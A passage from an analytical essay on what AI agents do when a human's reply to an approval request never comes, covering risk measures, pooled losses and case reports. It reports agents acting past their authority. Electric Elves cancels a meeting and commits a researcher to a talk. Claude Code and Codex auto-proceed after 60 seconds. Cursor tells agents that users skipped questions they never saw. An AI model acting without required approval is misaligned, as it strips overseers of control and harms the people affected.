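Consistency alone is also weak evidence that a nested measure reflects what the owner wants. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs step-by-step measures under which a particular policy is time-consistent, provided one assumption holds. If a measure can be fitted to a policy this way, the owner still has to check whether the measure's figures make sense.

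A milder version applies CVaR only where the harm is irreversible. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* shows that replacing CVaR with a plain average at any stage keeps the measure time-consistent and never raises it above ordinary CVaR. The agent could therefore average over reply times and apply CVaR only to the deletion. It would then treat deletion as costing $871,000 and prefer the fallback. This gives the earlier plan of waiting 89 hours and then falling back, and recalculating at any hour of the wait gives the same plan.

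### What the person can predict

The person who receives the help request needs to know what will happen if they don't answer. The responses differ greatly in this, even though they all start from the same 99% level.

| How the agent uses CVaR | What happens without an answer | Average cost | CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculates and changes its plan | Plans to delete after 17.6 hours, but falls back after 2.3 | $11,000 | $62,300 |
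| Commits to its first plan | Deletes after 17.6 hours | $1,661 | $30,100 |
| Plans around its later decisions, every hour | Falls back at once | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Applies CVaR at every hourly step | Falls back at once | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Averages the wait, applies CVaR to the deletion | Falls back after 89 hours | $1,859 | $49,600 |

The naive agent is the hardest to predict because it does not keep to the plan it states. It could truthfully tell the person that it intends to delete the records after 17.6 hours, but in about one request in six it would call off the job before three hours had passed, and a person who meant to reply that afternoon would be too late.

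Commitment is the easiest option to explain. The help request can give a deadline and state that the agent will delete the records if nobody answers by then. The owner can also check a single CVaR for the whole request against a log of past costs. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) lists this kind of interpretability among the main attractions of measures applied once. But commitment removes the protection the person would have if the agent could change its mind later. The agent will delete the records in about 1.2% of requests, even if it has since learned something the plan didn't anticipate, such as a court order to keep them.

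The owner could allow exceptions, but they should depend on specific events, such as a legal notice or a message that the person has left the company. If the owner let the agent fall back whenever its latest calculation favored doing so, the reversal after 2.3 hours would return.

Equilibrium planning and nesting both make the agent's behavior predictable, but only to someone who knows how often it reconsiders. Under either method, an agent that reconsiders every hour falls back immediately. If it could reconsider only every 89 hours, it would wait, because waiting 89 hours and then falling back would have a CVaR of $49,600. A developer might choose the interval for reasons unrelated to safety, without realizing that it determines whether the person gets any time to answer.

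An earlier deadline can also make an equilibrium agent wait longer. In another of Jin and Yang's examples, moving the final date from 5 to 4 delays stopping under the usual method from date 1 to date 2. They prove that a shorter horizon never delays stopping under their own solution. Nutz and Zhang find that the equilibrium in their problem is essentially unique with a final date, but that there can be several without one. An agent that waits without any limit might then have more than one consistent way to behave, and the person couldn't tell from the criterion alone which one to expect.

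If the agent averages the cost of the wait and applies CVaR only to the deletion, it can give the person a simple message that it will never delete the records without an answer and will call off the job after 89 hours. The drawback is that about one request in 850 leaves the owner with both the full wait and the fallback.

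## Does it matter that the agent acts many times and for other people?

An owner whose agent sends the deletion request once will probably never see a bad outcome, but a company that runs the agent for thousands of customers will see several a month. Suppose the company's agents send 100,000 requests a year, each with the odds and costs of the deletion example, and that harm in one case is independent of harm in another. If the agents wait 14 hours and then delete, about 1,720 requests a year end in deletion without an answer, and about 34 of those deletions destroy something needed.

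| Plan | Average cost per request | Cost of 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 hours, then delete | $1,656 | $166 million |
| Wait 89 hours, then fall back | $1,859 | $186 million |
| Wait until somebody answers | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Fall back at once | $60,000 | $6 billion |

### The argument from repetition

The average cost is only a forecast for one request, but over 100,000 requests it is close to the actual total, so the small extra cost of caution in each case adds up. A provider that bears all the costs pays about $20 million more a year if its agents wait 89 hours and then fall back, because it spends an extra $38 million on waiting and fallbacks to prevent $17 million of harm.

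The bill is less predictable than you would expect from the number of requests, because the losses have infinite variance. Halving the typical gap between the average harm and its expected value takes about 32 times as many requests, compared with four times as many if the variance were finite. Even so, the harm exceeds $38 million, the point at which the bolder plan costs more, in only about 4% of years.

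In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) makes the same argument about lives. She imagines a rescue center that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. She thinks many people would save the one, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But if someone must make the same choice for 100 independent rescues at once, the gamble saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. In her other case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such choices, staying kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

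The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which is barely better on average than saving one for certain. Over 100 rescues, that gamble has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the certain option would save. The chance of doing worse than the certain option falls below 0.5% only after more than 33,000 rescues.

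The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar case of repeated bets. According to Thoma, Samuelson's main concern was that expected utility theory cannot easily accommodate someone who refuses a gamble once but accepts a long series of the same one. To see why, suppose an owner prefers the cautious plan for any single request, however much the owner's other requests have cost. By the last of 1,000 requests, the other 999 have already cost whatever they cost, so the owner prefers the cautious plan. The same reasoning then applies to the 999th request, and so on back to the first. The owner should therefore be cautious every time, even though the bolder plan is cheaper on average.

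To avoid this conclusion, the owner has to accept that caution about one request depends on the losses from the others. That is reasonable if earlier losses have left the owner close to bankruptcy, but harder to defend when the losses are small. According to the abstract of Thoma's Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, expected utility theory rules out the mismatch between people's attitudes to small and large stakes but doesn't determine which attitude should change. So the mismatch could be a reason to be bolder with one request or more cautious with a thousand.

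Repetition also makes the average loss per request more predictable but the total loss less predictable. An owner who makes one request gains nothing from the provider's other 99,999 unless someone spreads the losses among owners. Otherwise, 34 owners a year lose about $500,000 each on average, and no owner's loss equals the average loss per request.

### When sharing losses makes things worse

Insurance is the usual way to share losses. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) restates the standard result that sharing independent losses with a finite mean leaves the average unchanged and reduces the variation around it. Every risk-averse member of a pool of similar companies therefore prefers to share.

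The result reverses for Pareto losses with an infinite mean. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that if *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ are independent losses from the same such distribution, and *θ*₁, …, *θ*ₙ are positive shares that sum to 1, then

P(*θ*₁*X*₁ + … + *θ*ₙ*X*ₙ > *x*) > P(*X*₁ > *x*), for every *x* above the minimum loss

A company that swaps its own loss for a share of everybody's is therefore more likely to lose more than any given amount.

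The proof is short for two equal shares and a tail index of 1. If we measure losses in units of the minimum, each loss exceeds *y* with probability 1/*y*.

1. Neither loss can be below 1, so their average is at least *x* whenever either loss is at least 2*x* − 1.
2. Each loss reaches 2*x* − 1 with probability 1/(2*x* − 1), so at least one of them does with probability (4*x* − 3)/(2*x* − 1)².
3. This is greater than 1/*x*, because *x*(4*x* − 3) exceeds (2*x* − 1)² by exactly *x* − 1.

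For an average loss above ten times the minimum, this gives a probability of at least 10.2%, compared with 10% for one loss. The exact figure is 11.5%, because two moderately large losses can also push the average above that threshold. Raising each loss to a power greater than 1 extends the result to an index below 1. This stretches large losses more than small ones, so the average of the raised losses is at least as large as the original average raised to the same power, and the inequality still holds.

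Chen and colleagues also cover losses that happen only sometimes, like those from the 2% of deletions that go wrong. Suppose several companies each make one deletion and split all losses equally. The table gives the chance that any one company pays more than $1 million.

| Companies sharing | Tail index 1.25 | Tail index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.095% | 0.49% |
| 10 | 0.064% | 0.80% |
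| 100 | 0.036% | 1.6% |

When companies share losses, each one makes smaller but more frequent payments. At a tail index of 1.25, the drop in size outweighs the rise in frequency, and a pool of 100 companies cuts each one's chance of a bill over $1 million by two thirds. At 0.7, the losses are so large that even a hundredth of one often exceeds $1 million, so the pool quadruples that chance.

Chen and colleagues prove that this reversal at every level is impossible for losses from the same distribution with a finite mean, except when all the losses are always equal. A cap on losses therefore removes the reversal, but only for the largest payments. With a $1 billion cap and 100 companies, no single loss can cost a member more than $10 million, so the pool protects its members against payments above that. It still makes a $1 million payment about four times as likely. Chen and colleagues also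 warn that the theorem doesn't show that a risk-averse person should refuse to share, since both choices have an infinitely bad expected utility.

For a provider, the theorem undermines the argument from repetition. The average harm over 100,000 requests is more likely to exceed any given level than the harm from one request, and Vincent reports a later result that spreading the exposure further raises that chance. If the provider assumes a tail index of 1.25 and has its agents delete after 14 hours, it would put the chance that a year's harm exceeds $1 billion at about 0.04%. If the index is really 0.7, which is within the range of estimates for cyber losses that Chen and Wang cite, the chance is about 6%.

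### When every copy makes the same mistake

Sharing can also fail when losses have a finite mean, if they happen together. Two economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity, work through an example in which the cause is a shared AI model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulate customer-service agents that can make payments. In 3% of episodes something goes wrong, such as an attack, and the chance of harm at each step rises from 0.4% to 18% while losses become harder to recover. A common factor makes these bad episodes tend to happen together, with a correlation of 0.55. They then calculate how much capital per agent a company needs to cover the recoverable losses at the 99% level:

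| Agents | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on one shared model | $782 |

The average loss is $59 per agent, and independent agents get closer to it as their number grows. Agents on a shared model need five times as much capital as independent ones, but still only about a third of what one agent needs alone.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that the shared part never averages out. Each agent's harm is the sum of its own independent loss, with mean *μ*, and a shock of size *M* that hits every agent at once with probability *p*. As the number of agents grows, the CVaR of the average harm at level *τ* approaches

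*M* × *p*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*

provided that *p* is at most 1 − *τ*. With *M* = 1, *p* = 3%, *μ* = 0.15 and a level of 95%, the limit is 0.75, while the average harm is only 0.18. Adding agents removes the risk in *μ* but not the shock.

They chose these numbers for illustration. They say that estimating the size and frequency of common shocks is largely unsolved, since a company may have seen only one such event or none. The formula also assumes that the agents' separate losses have a finite variance, but the deletion losses don't have one.

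The assumption matters for the provider with 100,000 requests. Suppose the 2% chance of harm is the chance that a faulty update makes every copy of the agent misjudge, for the whole year, which records it may ask to delete. Then in 98 years out of 100 no deletion destroys anything needed, and in the other two all 1,720 do, at an average cost of $861 million a year. Each request still has a 2% chance of harm and an expected cost of $1,656, so the expected-cost rule treats the two providers alike. But the average harm over the worst 2% of years rises from about $210 million to $861 million.

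The argument from repetition is now much weaker. The provider makes 100,000 requests a year but faces the chance of a fault only once a year, so it may run for decades before its average is reliable. Its records will probably show no harmful deletions, which could lead it to shorten the wait.

For a fleet of coding agents that could delete a production database, Nagaraj and Lee recommend releasing updates in stages, so that a fault reaches fewer copies. If the provider tried each update on a tenth of its agents and found the fault before going further, the bad year would cost about $86 million. Reviewing deletions afterwards doesn't help, because the data is gone. The remaining option is to remove the agents' ability to delete, or to give it to only a few of them.

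Using several different models is only a partial remedy. In another calculation by Nagaraj and Lee, the agents share no model but copy one another more under stress, passing on 60% of their neighbors' behavior instead of 10%. The CVaR of the average harm is then 0.29 against a mean of 0.17, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee assume this copying, but they propose experiments that could measure it.

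### Whose caution should the agent copy?

Thoma's rescue center and self-driving car examples show that the right amount of caution can depend on whose decision it is. An artificial agent that cannot bear moral responsibility acts on behalf of a person, but it is often unclear which person. Thoma calls this the "moral proxy problem". The agent may act for its user, who faces one choice, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of choices at once.

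Thoma argues that an agent standing in for the user should be able to share the user's caution. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, so one option is to let each user adjust the agent's attitude to risk. If the designer can't learn users' attitudes, Thoma suggests adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude, which is much the same as Buchak's rule. An agent standing in for the designer should instead be neutral about risk in each case, because the combined result across cases is then almost certainly better. Programmers usually train agents to maximize an expected score, and Thoma observes that this implicitly takes the designer's side. A developer that writes one rule on risk for every copy of its model also makes that choice for all its users.

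She gives reasons on both sides:

- Users live closer to the harm than designers do, and may feel responsible for it. Holding them to account for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases seems unfair.
- Leaving each user to decide respects reasonable disagreement.
- Designers do in fact settle thousands of cases, and ignoring the combined result means knowingly accepting more deaths.
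- Which user's agent ends up causing harm is partly luck, which favors placing responsibility on a larger group.

Thoma argues that the agent can't represent everybody, because where the two perspectives call for different actions, the designer has to pick one before the agent can act. She also denies that users would all agree to a neutral rule for the common good. In her examples nobody's choice affects anybody else's odds, so a cautious user gains nothing when other users take more risk.

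Her case for risk neutrality on the designer's side depends on the agents' errors being independent, which she assumes explicitly. Handling many requests supports neutrality only to the extent that this assumption holds. A provider whose agents share a fault is in a position closer to the single rescue, with one large gamble a year. It then has the same reason for caution as the user, and a larger sum at stake.

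Where errors are independent and money can make up for a loss, the provider can remove most of the conflict by promising compensation, so that a cautious owner no longer fears the loss. Its agents would delete after 14 hours, and adding about $172 to the price of each request would cover the average harm. This doesn't work for an archive that money can't replace, or for losses with an infinite mean, since no finite premium covers their average.

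### Can one person's caution be rational?

Thoma's argument for cautious users assumes that caution can be rational even when it gives a person less of what they value on average. Expected utility theory rules this out because it allows caution only through the score assigned to each outcome. Buchak defends her alternative, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

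One way to see the difference, set out in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), is to rewrite expected utility as a series of improvements. List an option's possible results from worst to best, with values *u*₁ to *u*ₖ. Start from the worst value, which is guaranteed, and add each improvement multiplied by the chance *pⱼ* of getting at least that much. Buchak's theory then applies a function *r* to each chance:

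value = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₖ)(*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. With the weighting used earlier for the deletion, *r*(*p*) = *p*², an option's value is the average result of the worse of two independent tries. A 50% chance of saving three people is then worth 0.75, so a person with this attitude saves one for certain. When 100 such rescues are decided together, gambling on all of them is worth about 141.5, compared with 100 for the certain option, so the same person gambles, and the two choices that seemed inconsistent follow from one attitude to risk.

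The person gambles only if they fix all 100 choices in advance. If they decide the rescues one at a time and treat the earlier ones as settled, the last gamble is again worth 0.75, and Samuelson's backward reasoning leads them to the certain option every time. A designer can fix the choices in advance but a user usually can't, so the conflict between designer and user becomes a problem of time consistency within one person.

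The main disagreement is over what may affect an option's value. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes the target of her objection as "global neutrality", the requirement that improving one possible result by a fixed amount always adds the same value, whatever the other possible results are. Buchak thinks a reasonable person may also care how the results are spread. Critics have several replies:

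- *The choices don't match the valuations.* *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) objects that anybody who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't line up with their own estimates of what the options are worth. Buchak can answer that an estimate of this kind is an average, and whether only the average matters is the point in dispute.
- *The theory is unnecessary.* One can describe the results more finely, so that saving nobody after turning down a certain rescue is worse than just saving nobody. Expected utility then permits the cautious choice. But if any feature of a choice can count as part of its result, the theory rules out very little.
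- *It makes people pay to avoid harmless coin tosses.* *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) points out that the theory breaks a condition called Betweenness, under which somebody indifferent between two options is also indifferent to choosing between them at random. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the deletion is as bad as a certain payment of about $19,900, but a coin toss between the two is as bad as paying $24,700.

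The coin toss is the most damaging of these, because an owner's ordinary caution doesn't explain paying $4,800 to avoid it. Yet *Rational risk‐aversion* also finds expected utility too restrictive. The strongest evidence on Buchak's side comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved that a person who maximizes expected utility and would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Few people are that timid, so a curved score for money cannot fully explain ordinary caution about small bets. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) treats this result as a motivation for theories like Buchak's.

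For one owner with one request, the dispute matters less than it seems. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², waiting 14 hours and then deleting is as bad as a sure cost of about $2,810, and waiting 89 hours and then falling back is as bad as a sure cost of about $3,220. The bolder plan is still better because the weighting roughly doubles the importance of every rare cost, including the long waits and the fallback. An owner who wants the cautious plan needs a different reason, such as doubt about the tail index or a loss that would end the business. Either would justify paying about $200 more per request.

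### People nobody asked

The owner and the provider chose to use the agent, but the records may describe customers, patients or employees who did not, and who would suffer if the records disappeared. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, count people as at ethical risk from an AI system when they depend on somebody else's decisions about it and could be wronged or harmed if that person fails to meet his or her responsibilities.

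Harm to other people changes the calculation, because the formula for the best time to stop waiting adds the cost of delay to the harm as if one person bore both. Suppose the owner bears the cost of delay but customers bear 80% of the harm. If the agent counts only the owner's share, it will estimate the expected harm of proceeding at $2,000 instead of $10,000.

| | Agent counts all the harm | Agent counts only the owner's |
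|---|---|---|
| Waits before deleting | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| Deletes without an answer | 1.7% of requests | 19% of requests |
| Average cost to the owner | $1,518 | $1,230 |
| Average cost to customers | $138 | $1,540 |

The owner saves $288 per request, and the customers lose about $1,400. Repetition makes this worse, since the owner saves money every time and the harm falls on different people.

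Counting all the harm corrects the total but doesn't account for how the harm is distributed. Thoma notes a common objection that expected utility, as designers usually apply it, ignores how risk is distributed among people before the outcome is known. If one of two people must suffer the same harm, choosing one of them outright counts as equal to tossing a fair coin under the theory, though the coin seems fairer. Similarly, a provider could assign the riskiest deletions to the customers least likely to complain without raising the average harm.

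The case for adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk is stronger for the customers than for the owner. The provider can ask the owner how much risk to take, and the owner benefits when the agent acts quickly. Customers usually aren't asked and don't benefit. Even a prompt reply to the help request would not mean they had consented, because the reply comes from the owner.

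## What agents have done when no answer came

Developers have to decide in advance what an agent does when nobody replies. Most have used something simpler than any of the rules above, either a fixed limit on the wait or no limit. The best-documented cases are a system of meeting agents from around 2000 and the coding assistants of 2026.

### Meetings in a research group

Electric Elves was a system of software agents that Scerri and colleagues ran for their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. In the first version, Friday recorded about a dozen facts for each decision, asked the user what to do, and asked whether to decide such cases alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two sets of rules, one for what to do and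 one for when to ask.

When its rules required Friday to ask its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Other people came to the meeting room and waited for word from the missing person's Friday, but none came. An agent that waits like this acts as if delay were harmless. The delay may have been nearly harmless to the absent user, but it wasted the time of the colleagues in the room.

The researchers then gave the user five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but the time limit contributed to two failures. One was the wrongly cancelled weekly meeting mentioned earlier. In the other, Friday committed Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, to a presentation he didn't want to give, partly because it had generalized too far from a few earlier answers.

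A fixed limit is the same whatever the agent will do when time runs out. With the reply times and hourly cost of the deletion example, five minutes is the best limit only if acting without an answer costs about $720 on average, the same as waiting 43 minutes. But deleting the records has an expected harm of $10,000. Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should either explicitly weigh the harm a risky decision could cause or take a less harmful step, such as postponing the meeting.

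Delay can go wrong too. One Friday agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Each postponement followed a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. The agent considered only the next step, and one long postponement would have inconvenienced the others less.

The later version used the expected-cost calculation described earlier. It ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible, and that Friday often passed a decision back and forth several times when a user didn't respond. The same people designed, used and judged the system, so this is weak evidence that it chose well, but better evidence that an agent can make the calculation every day for people who often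 don't answer.

They also ran experiments on the model. The agent acted alone more often when the penalty for handing over control was higher, as one would expect. Less obviously, it also acted alone more often when the penalty for changing the schedule was very low or very high than when it was moderate.

Some users wanted more control than the calculation gave them, such as a guarantee that Friday would ask them in particular circumstances, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. This resembles precaution for catastrophes only, with fixed rules for a few listed actions and expected cost for the rest. The guarantee covers only the actions that somebody thought to list. For the deletion, a ban on acting without an answer means the agent waits and then falls back, as in the earlier plan.

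### Sixty seconds to answer

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that pauses the work and offers the user a few options, such as which of two designs to build. In version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on July 1, 2026, the pause lasted no more than 60 seconds. If the user had not responded by then, the software sent the model a message that the user might be away and that it should proceed on its best judgment.

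nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* gives the fullest account of the change. It is an opinion piece that summarizes developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program. The site promotes rival tools, but Anthropic's later statements agree with the main facts. According to the piece, a countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered only some of a set of questions, the software submitted those answers and left the model to guess the rest.

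The timer didn't apply to permission prompts, in which the user approves a particular action, so no deletion should have gone ahead just because the user didn't answer. But some teams turn those prompts off or approve whole types of command in advance, and a question may then be the only point where the agent stops.

Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*, list more than thirty changes but not the time limit, so users had no warning of it. Several of the listed changes concern unanswered requests. Sessions that need input could now trigger a notification, which should shorten the wait. Background agents that finished a piece of code would save it and open a draft for review instead of stopping to ask, which replaces a question with a step that people can undo. A message from another agent would still never count as the user's approval.

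Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates the reversal to July 3. Anthropic wrote in its notes for that version that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a time limit. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, lists the options as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and "never", which is the default. Each user chooses individually, because the software ignores this setting in a project's shared settings.

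The older behavior may have continued on some machines after the fix. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a developer's blog post dated July 9, 2026, describes Claude Code answering three of its own questions while the developer was still thinking about them.

### The developer's reasons and the users' objections

Thariq, the Claude Code team member who built the question tool and made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that he had received a lot of feedback that questions were blocking long jobs unexpectedly, and that colleagues who tried the time limit had liked it. He apologized and wrote that the change should have been opt-in and in the release notes. He hadn't intended the tool as a safety gate, but he recognized that some users treated it as one.

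Users raised several objections in the replies:

- Sixty seconds is too short. One person had turned to a second screen to look up the answer, and by the time they turned back the agent had moved on.
- The tool covers authorization, missing information and preferences, which shouldn't share one time limit.
- The model had no way to mark how serious a question was.
- A wrong guess can destroy work that nobody has saved, or change a remote server in ways that nobody can reverse.

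Others, who had come back to a job that should have run for hours and found it stopped at an early question, defended the idea. One thought the models were good enough to choose for themselves and let the user correct them later, which also makes it easier to run many agents at once. Another argued that nobody should rely on the model to ask, and that limits on dangerous actions should come from outside the model.

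People disagree largely because they had different questions in mind. Suppose the agent asks an ordinary question, and a wrong guess would waste an hour of work, which costs $1,000. If the guess has an even chance of being wrong, the expected harm of proceeding is $500. The table compares this question with the deletion request, using the example's reply times and hourly cost for both.

| Setting | Chance of acting without an answer | Average cost, deletion | Average cost, ordinary question |
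|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 98% | $9,772 | $504 |
| 5 minutes | 89% | $8,947 | $522 |
| 10 minutes | 79% | $8,084 | $545 |
| Never | 0% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

"Never" is the best of the four settings for the deletion and the worst for the ordinary question. The formula for expected cost gives an ideal limit of 14 hours for the deletion, half an hour for a question with an expected harm of $1,000, and zero for the ordinary question.

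If one question in 20 is as serious as the deletion, a 60-second limit on every question costs $968 per question on average, while waiting without limit costs $2,000. The time limit is therefore cheaper on average even for a user who sometimes faces a serious question. But an agent with that limit deletes the records without an answer 98% of the time, and the user may have badly underestimated the average harm behind the $968 figure. Waiting up to 60 seconds on ordinary questions and without limit on serious ones costs only $579, so sorting the questions saves more than choosing the right single limit. This works only if the agent or the harness recognizes the serious questions.

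### Thinking or away?

The 60-second limit also rested on the assumption that a silent user had probably left. Suppose the user has an 80% chance of being at the keyboard when a question appears. Suppose also that users at the keyboard take two minutes to answer on average, users who are away take two hours, and both reply times are exponentially distributed. The chance that the user is still there is then 71% after 60 seconds of silence, 26% after five minutes and 3% after ten. Under these assumptions, a message that the user may be away is a poor guess after one minute but a good one after ten.

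A better remedy is for the user to say how long they will be gone. One person who replied to Thariq tells the agent something like "I'm going to go make dinner" and gives it two hours of work. They find this usually works. The agent then has a fair idea of when an answer will come without having to infer it from silence.

The opt-in version also changed what happens when the time runs out. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), the software takes whichever option the user currently has selected, or none if nothing is selected, rather than the option the agent recommends. None of the rules in the earlier sections would choose this way. The timeout is a safe fallback if the selection happens to be on "call off the job", but it deletes the records if the user moved the selection to "delete" while reading the list and then answered the phone.

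### Denying the request instead

In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that handles permission prompts the opposite way. When the agent attempts an action that would need the user's approval, the software denies it immediately and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. The worst-case rule recommends the same immediate fallback for the deletion. If the agent can attempt a command again tomorrow, the fallback may do almost no harm, and then immediate denial also has the lowest expected cost, but for the deletion its expected cost is far higher than that of waiting.

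Other changes from the same weeks concern approvals that come from a program, which can fail to answer just as a person can. In auto mode, an automatic check replaces some of the prompts. When auto mode cannot get a result from Anthropic's server under certain configurations, the software now asks the user or denies the action. Developers can also choose to have an action blocked if their own approval program fails.

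OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, traces the timer to an optional field in the agent's question. If the field is present, the program running Codex may resolve the question after the time given in the field, which Mercer says is 60 seconds in planning mode. As of July 31, 2026, users were still waiting for a setting to turn the timer off, and Mercer advised instructing Codex to omit the field.

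A separate time limit for each question could in principle suit the stakes better than one limit for all questions. But in this design, the agent can decide how long to wait for supervision. An agent that underestimates the harm from a wrong guess will also allow too little time for the answer that would correct it.

### A timeout that looked like an answer

Claude Code at least correctly informed the model that no response had come. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, sometimes informed the agent that the user had skipped the question when the user had done nothing, and instructed it to continue with the information it already had.

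*AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026), a post on Cursor's forum, reported false skips, in which the tool returns a skip the user never made. Baillie posted it after an overnight session in which one question was skipped after only 44 seconds. Baillie then left eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours, and all eight ended in a false skip after between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes. The delays differed by a factor of up to 7.6 even when Baillie repeated the same form of question, so the form of the question didn't cause the variation. In at least one case the false skip arrived while Baillie was typing answers, and the software discarded them.

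Cursor's staff confirmed a bug. When a connection dropped after sitting idle for too long, the software closed the open question with an empty result, which it then turned into the message about skipping. In another thread, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member instead described the behavior as a default meant to suit most users. Users in both threads asked that the software report a timeout as a timeout.

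A false skip is worse than silence. An agent that knows nobody has answered can still apply any of the rules, whether that means waiting longer or taking the fallback. An agent that receives a false skip believes the person saw the question and left the choice to it, so it applies even a well-designed rule to a situation that doesn't exist.

Suppose the deletion request met one of Baillie's eight delays, each equally likely. With the example's reply times, 29% of requests would end in a false skip before the person answered. If the agent then deleted the records every time, the average cost would be about $3,640, more than twice that of the best plan. If people deliberately skipped one request in 20, about 85% of the skips the agent received would be false. An agent that knew this could give skips less weight, but the message didn't include that information.

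Baillie's remedy was a standing instruction telling the agent to record the time before and after each question, ignore the skip message, ask again in plain text and stop. Staff called this sensible. It makes the agent wait indefinitely again, but this helps only users who know about the problem.

The repair took several attempts. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, from June 2026, staff said that recent versions had removed the automatic skip. The user tested version 3.7.40 by leaving the question alone, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it, and the software skipped the question each time. Staff later announced that from version 3.10 the agent would keep waiting, even if the connection dropped. They did not add a separate message for timeouts, so if another fault closes a question early, the agent may again mistake that for the user's choice.

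### Written guidance

A harness decides when the wait ends, but the model's training affects what the agent does next. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior that the company wants from its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail in situations that nobody anticipated. It thinks clear rules make most sense in three circumstances:

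- Errors are so costly that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behavior.
- Individual judgment may not be reliable enough.
- Without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

When an agent asks to delete records that have no backup and gets no answer, deleting them anyway may cause a large and permanent loss. The agent asked because it can't judge whether anyone needs the records. If silence led to deletion, anyone who could keep the request from reaching the person could also get the records destroyed. So even a developer who usually trusts the model's judgment has good reason to set the rule for this case in advance.

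The same document gives a reason to keep such a rule narrow. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be helpful in a "refuse-if-in-doubt" way, and it warns that training a model on one narrow behavior can change its behavior broadly. Its example is a rule always to recommend professional help, which might teach the model to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. An agent trained never to act without an answer could similarly become timid about ordinary questions, where a wrong guess wastes an hour. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends, which is a reason to have the harness enforce the rule as well.

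### Low variance and low tail risk

The wording of a cautious rule matters. A developer might tell an agent to accept a somewhat worse average outcome in return for lower variance, meaning less spread around the average. That is a different aim from limiting the worst outcomes, as two options with the same average cost show:

| Option | Average cost | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 1% |
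|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $0 or $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 99% chance of $9,100, 1% chance of $99,100 | $10,000 | $8,955 | $99,100 |

An agent that minimizes variance chooses the second option, although its worst 1% of outcomes cost about five times as much. Variance rises with any departure from the average, including paying nothing, but an owner who fears losing the archive cares only about costs above the average.

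In the deletion example, variance gives even less guidance, because it is infinite both for deleting now and for waiting for an answer. The immediate fallback has zero variance, so an agent that minimized variance would choose it on every request. If a developer wants to protect archives, a rule specifically about destroying them is safer than a rule to reduce variance.

### Tests that leave the delay fixed

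None of the agents in these cases was tested by deliberately varying how long a person took to answer. Baillie's eight trials measured how long the software waited before it gave up, with the person silent throughout. The experiments by Scerri and colleagues come closer, because they compared strategies across a range of expected reply times and varied how fast the cost of waiting grew. Leaving the decision with the person was not always better than postponing the meeting and then letting the agent decide, nor was it always worse. But these results were calculated from a model in which the agent already knew the pattern of replies. Wang and colleagues also varied the person's availability, though only in simulation, and their agents never acted on a guess.

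*AgentAbstain* covers the decision to hold back, which comes before any request. Testing what an agent does while its request goes unanswered would take a different design. A developer could give the agent the same task many times and withhold the reply to its request for a minute, an hour, a day or forever. The developer would also have to vary separately whether the action can be undone and how much harm it could do. Otherwise, waiting on a harmless question might look safe and sensibly guessing the answer might look reckless. The test harness could simulate the delays by telling the agent how much time had passed.
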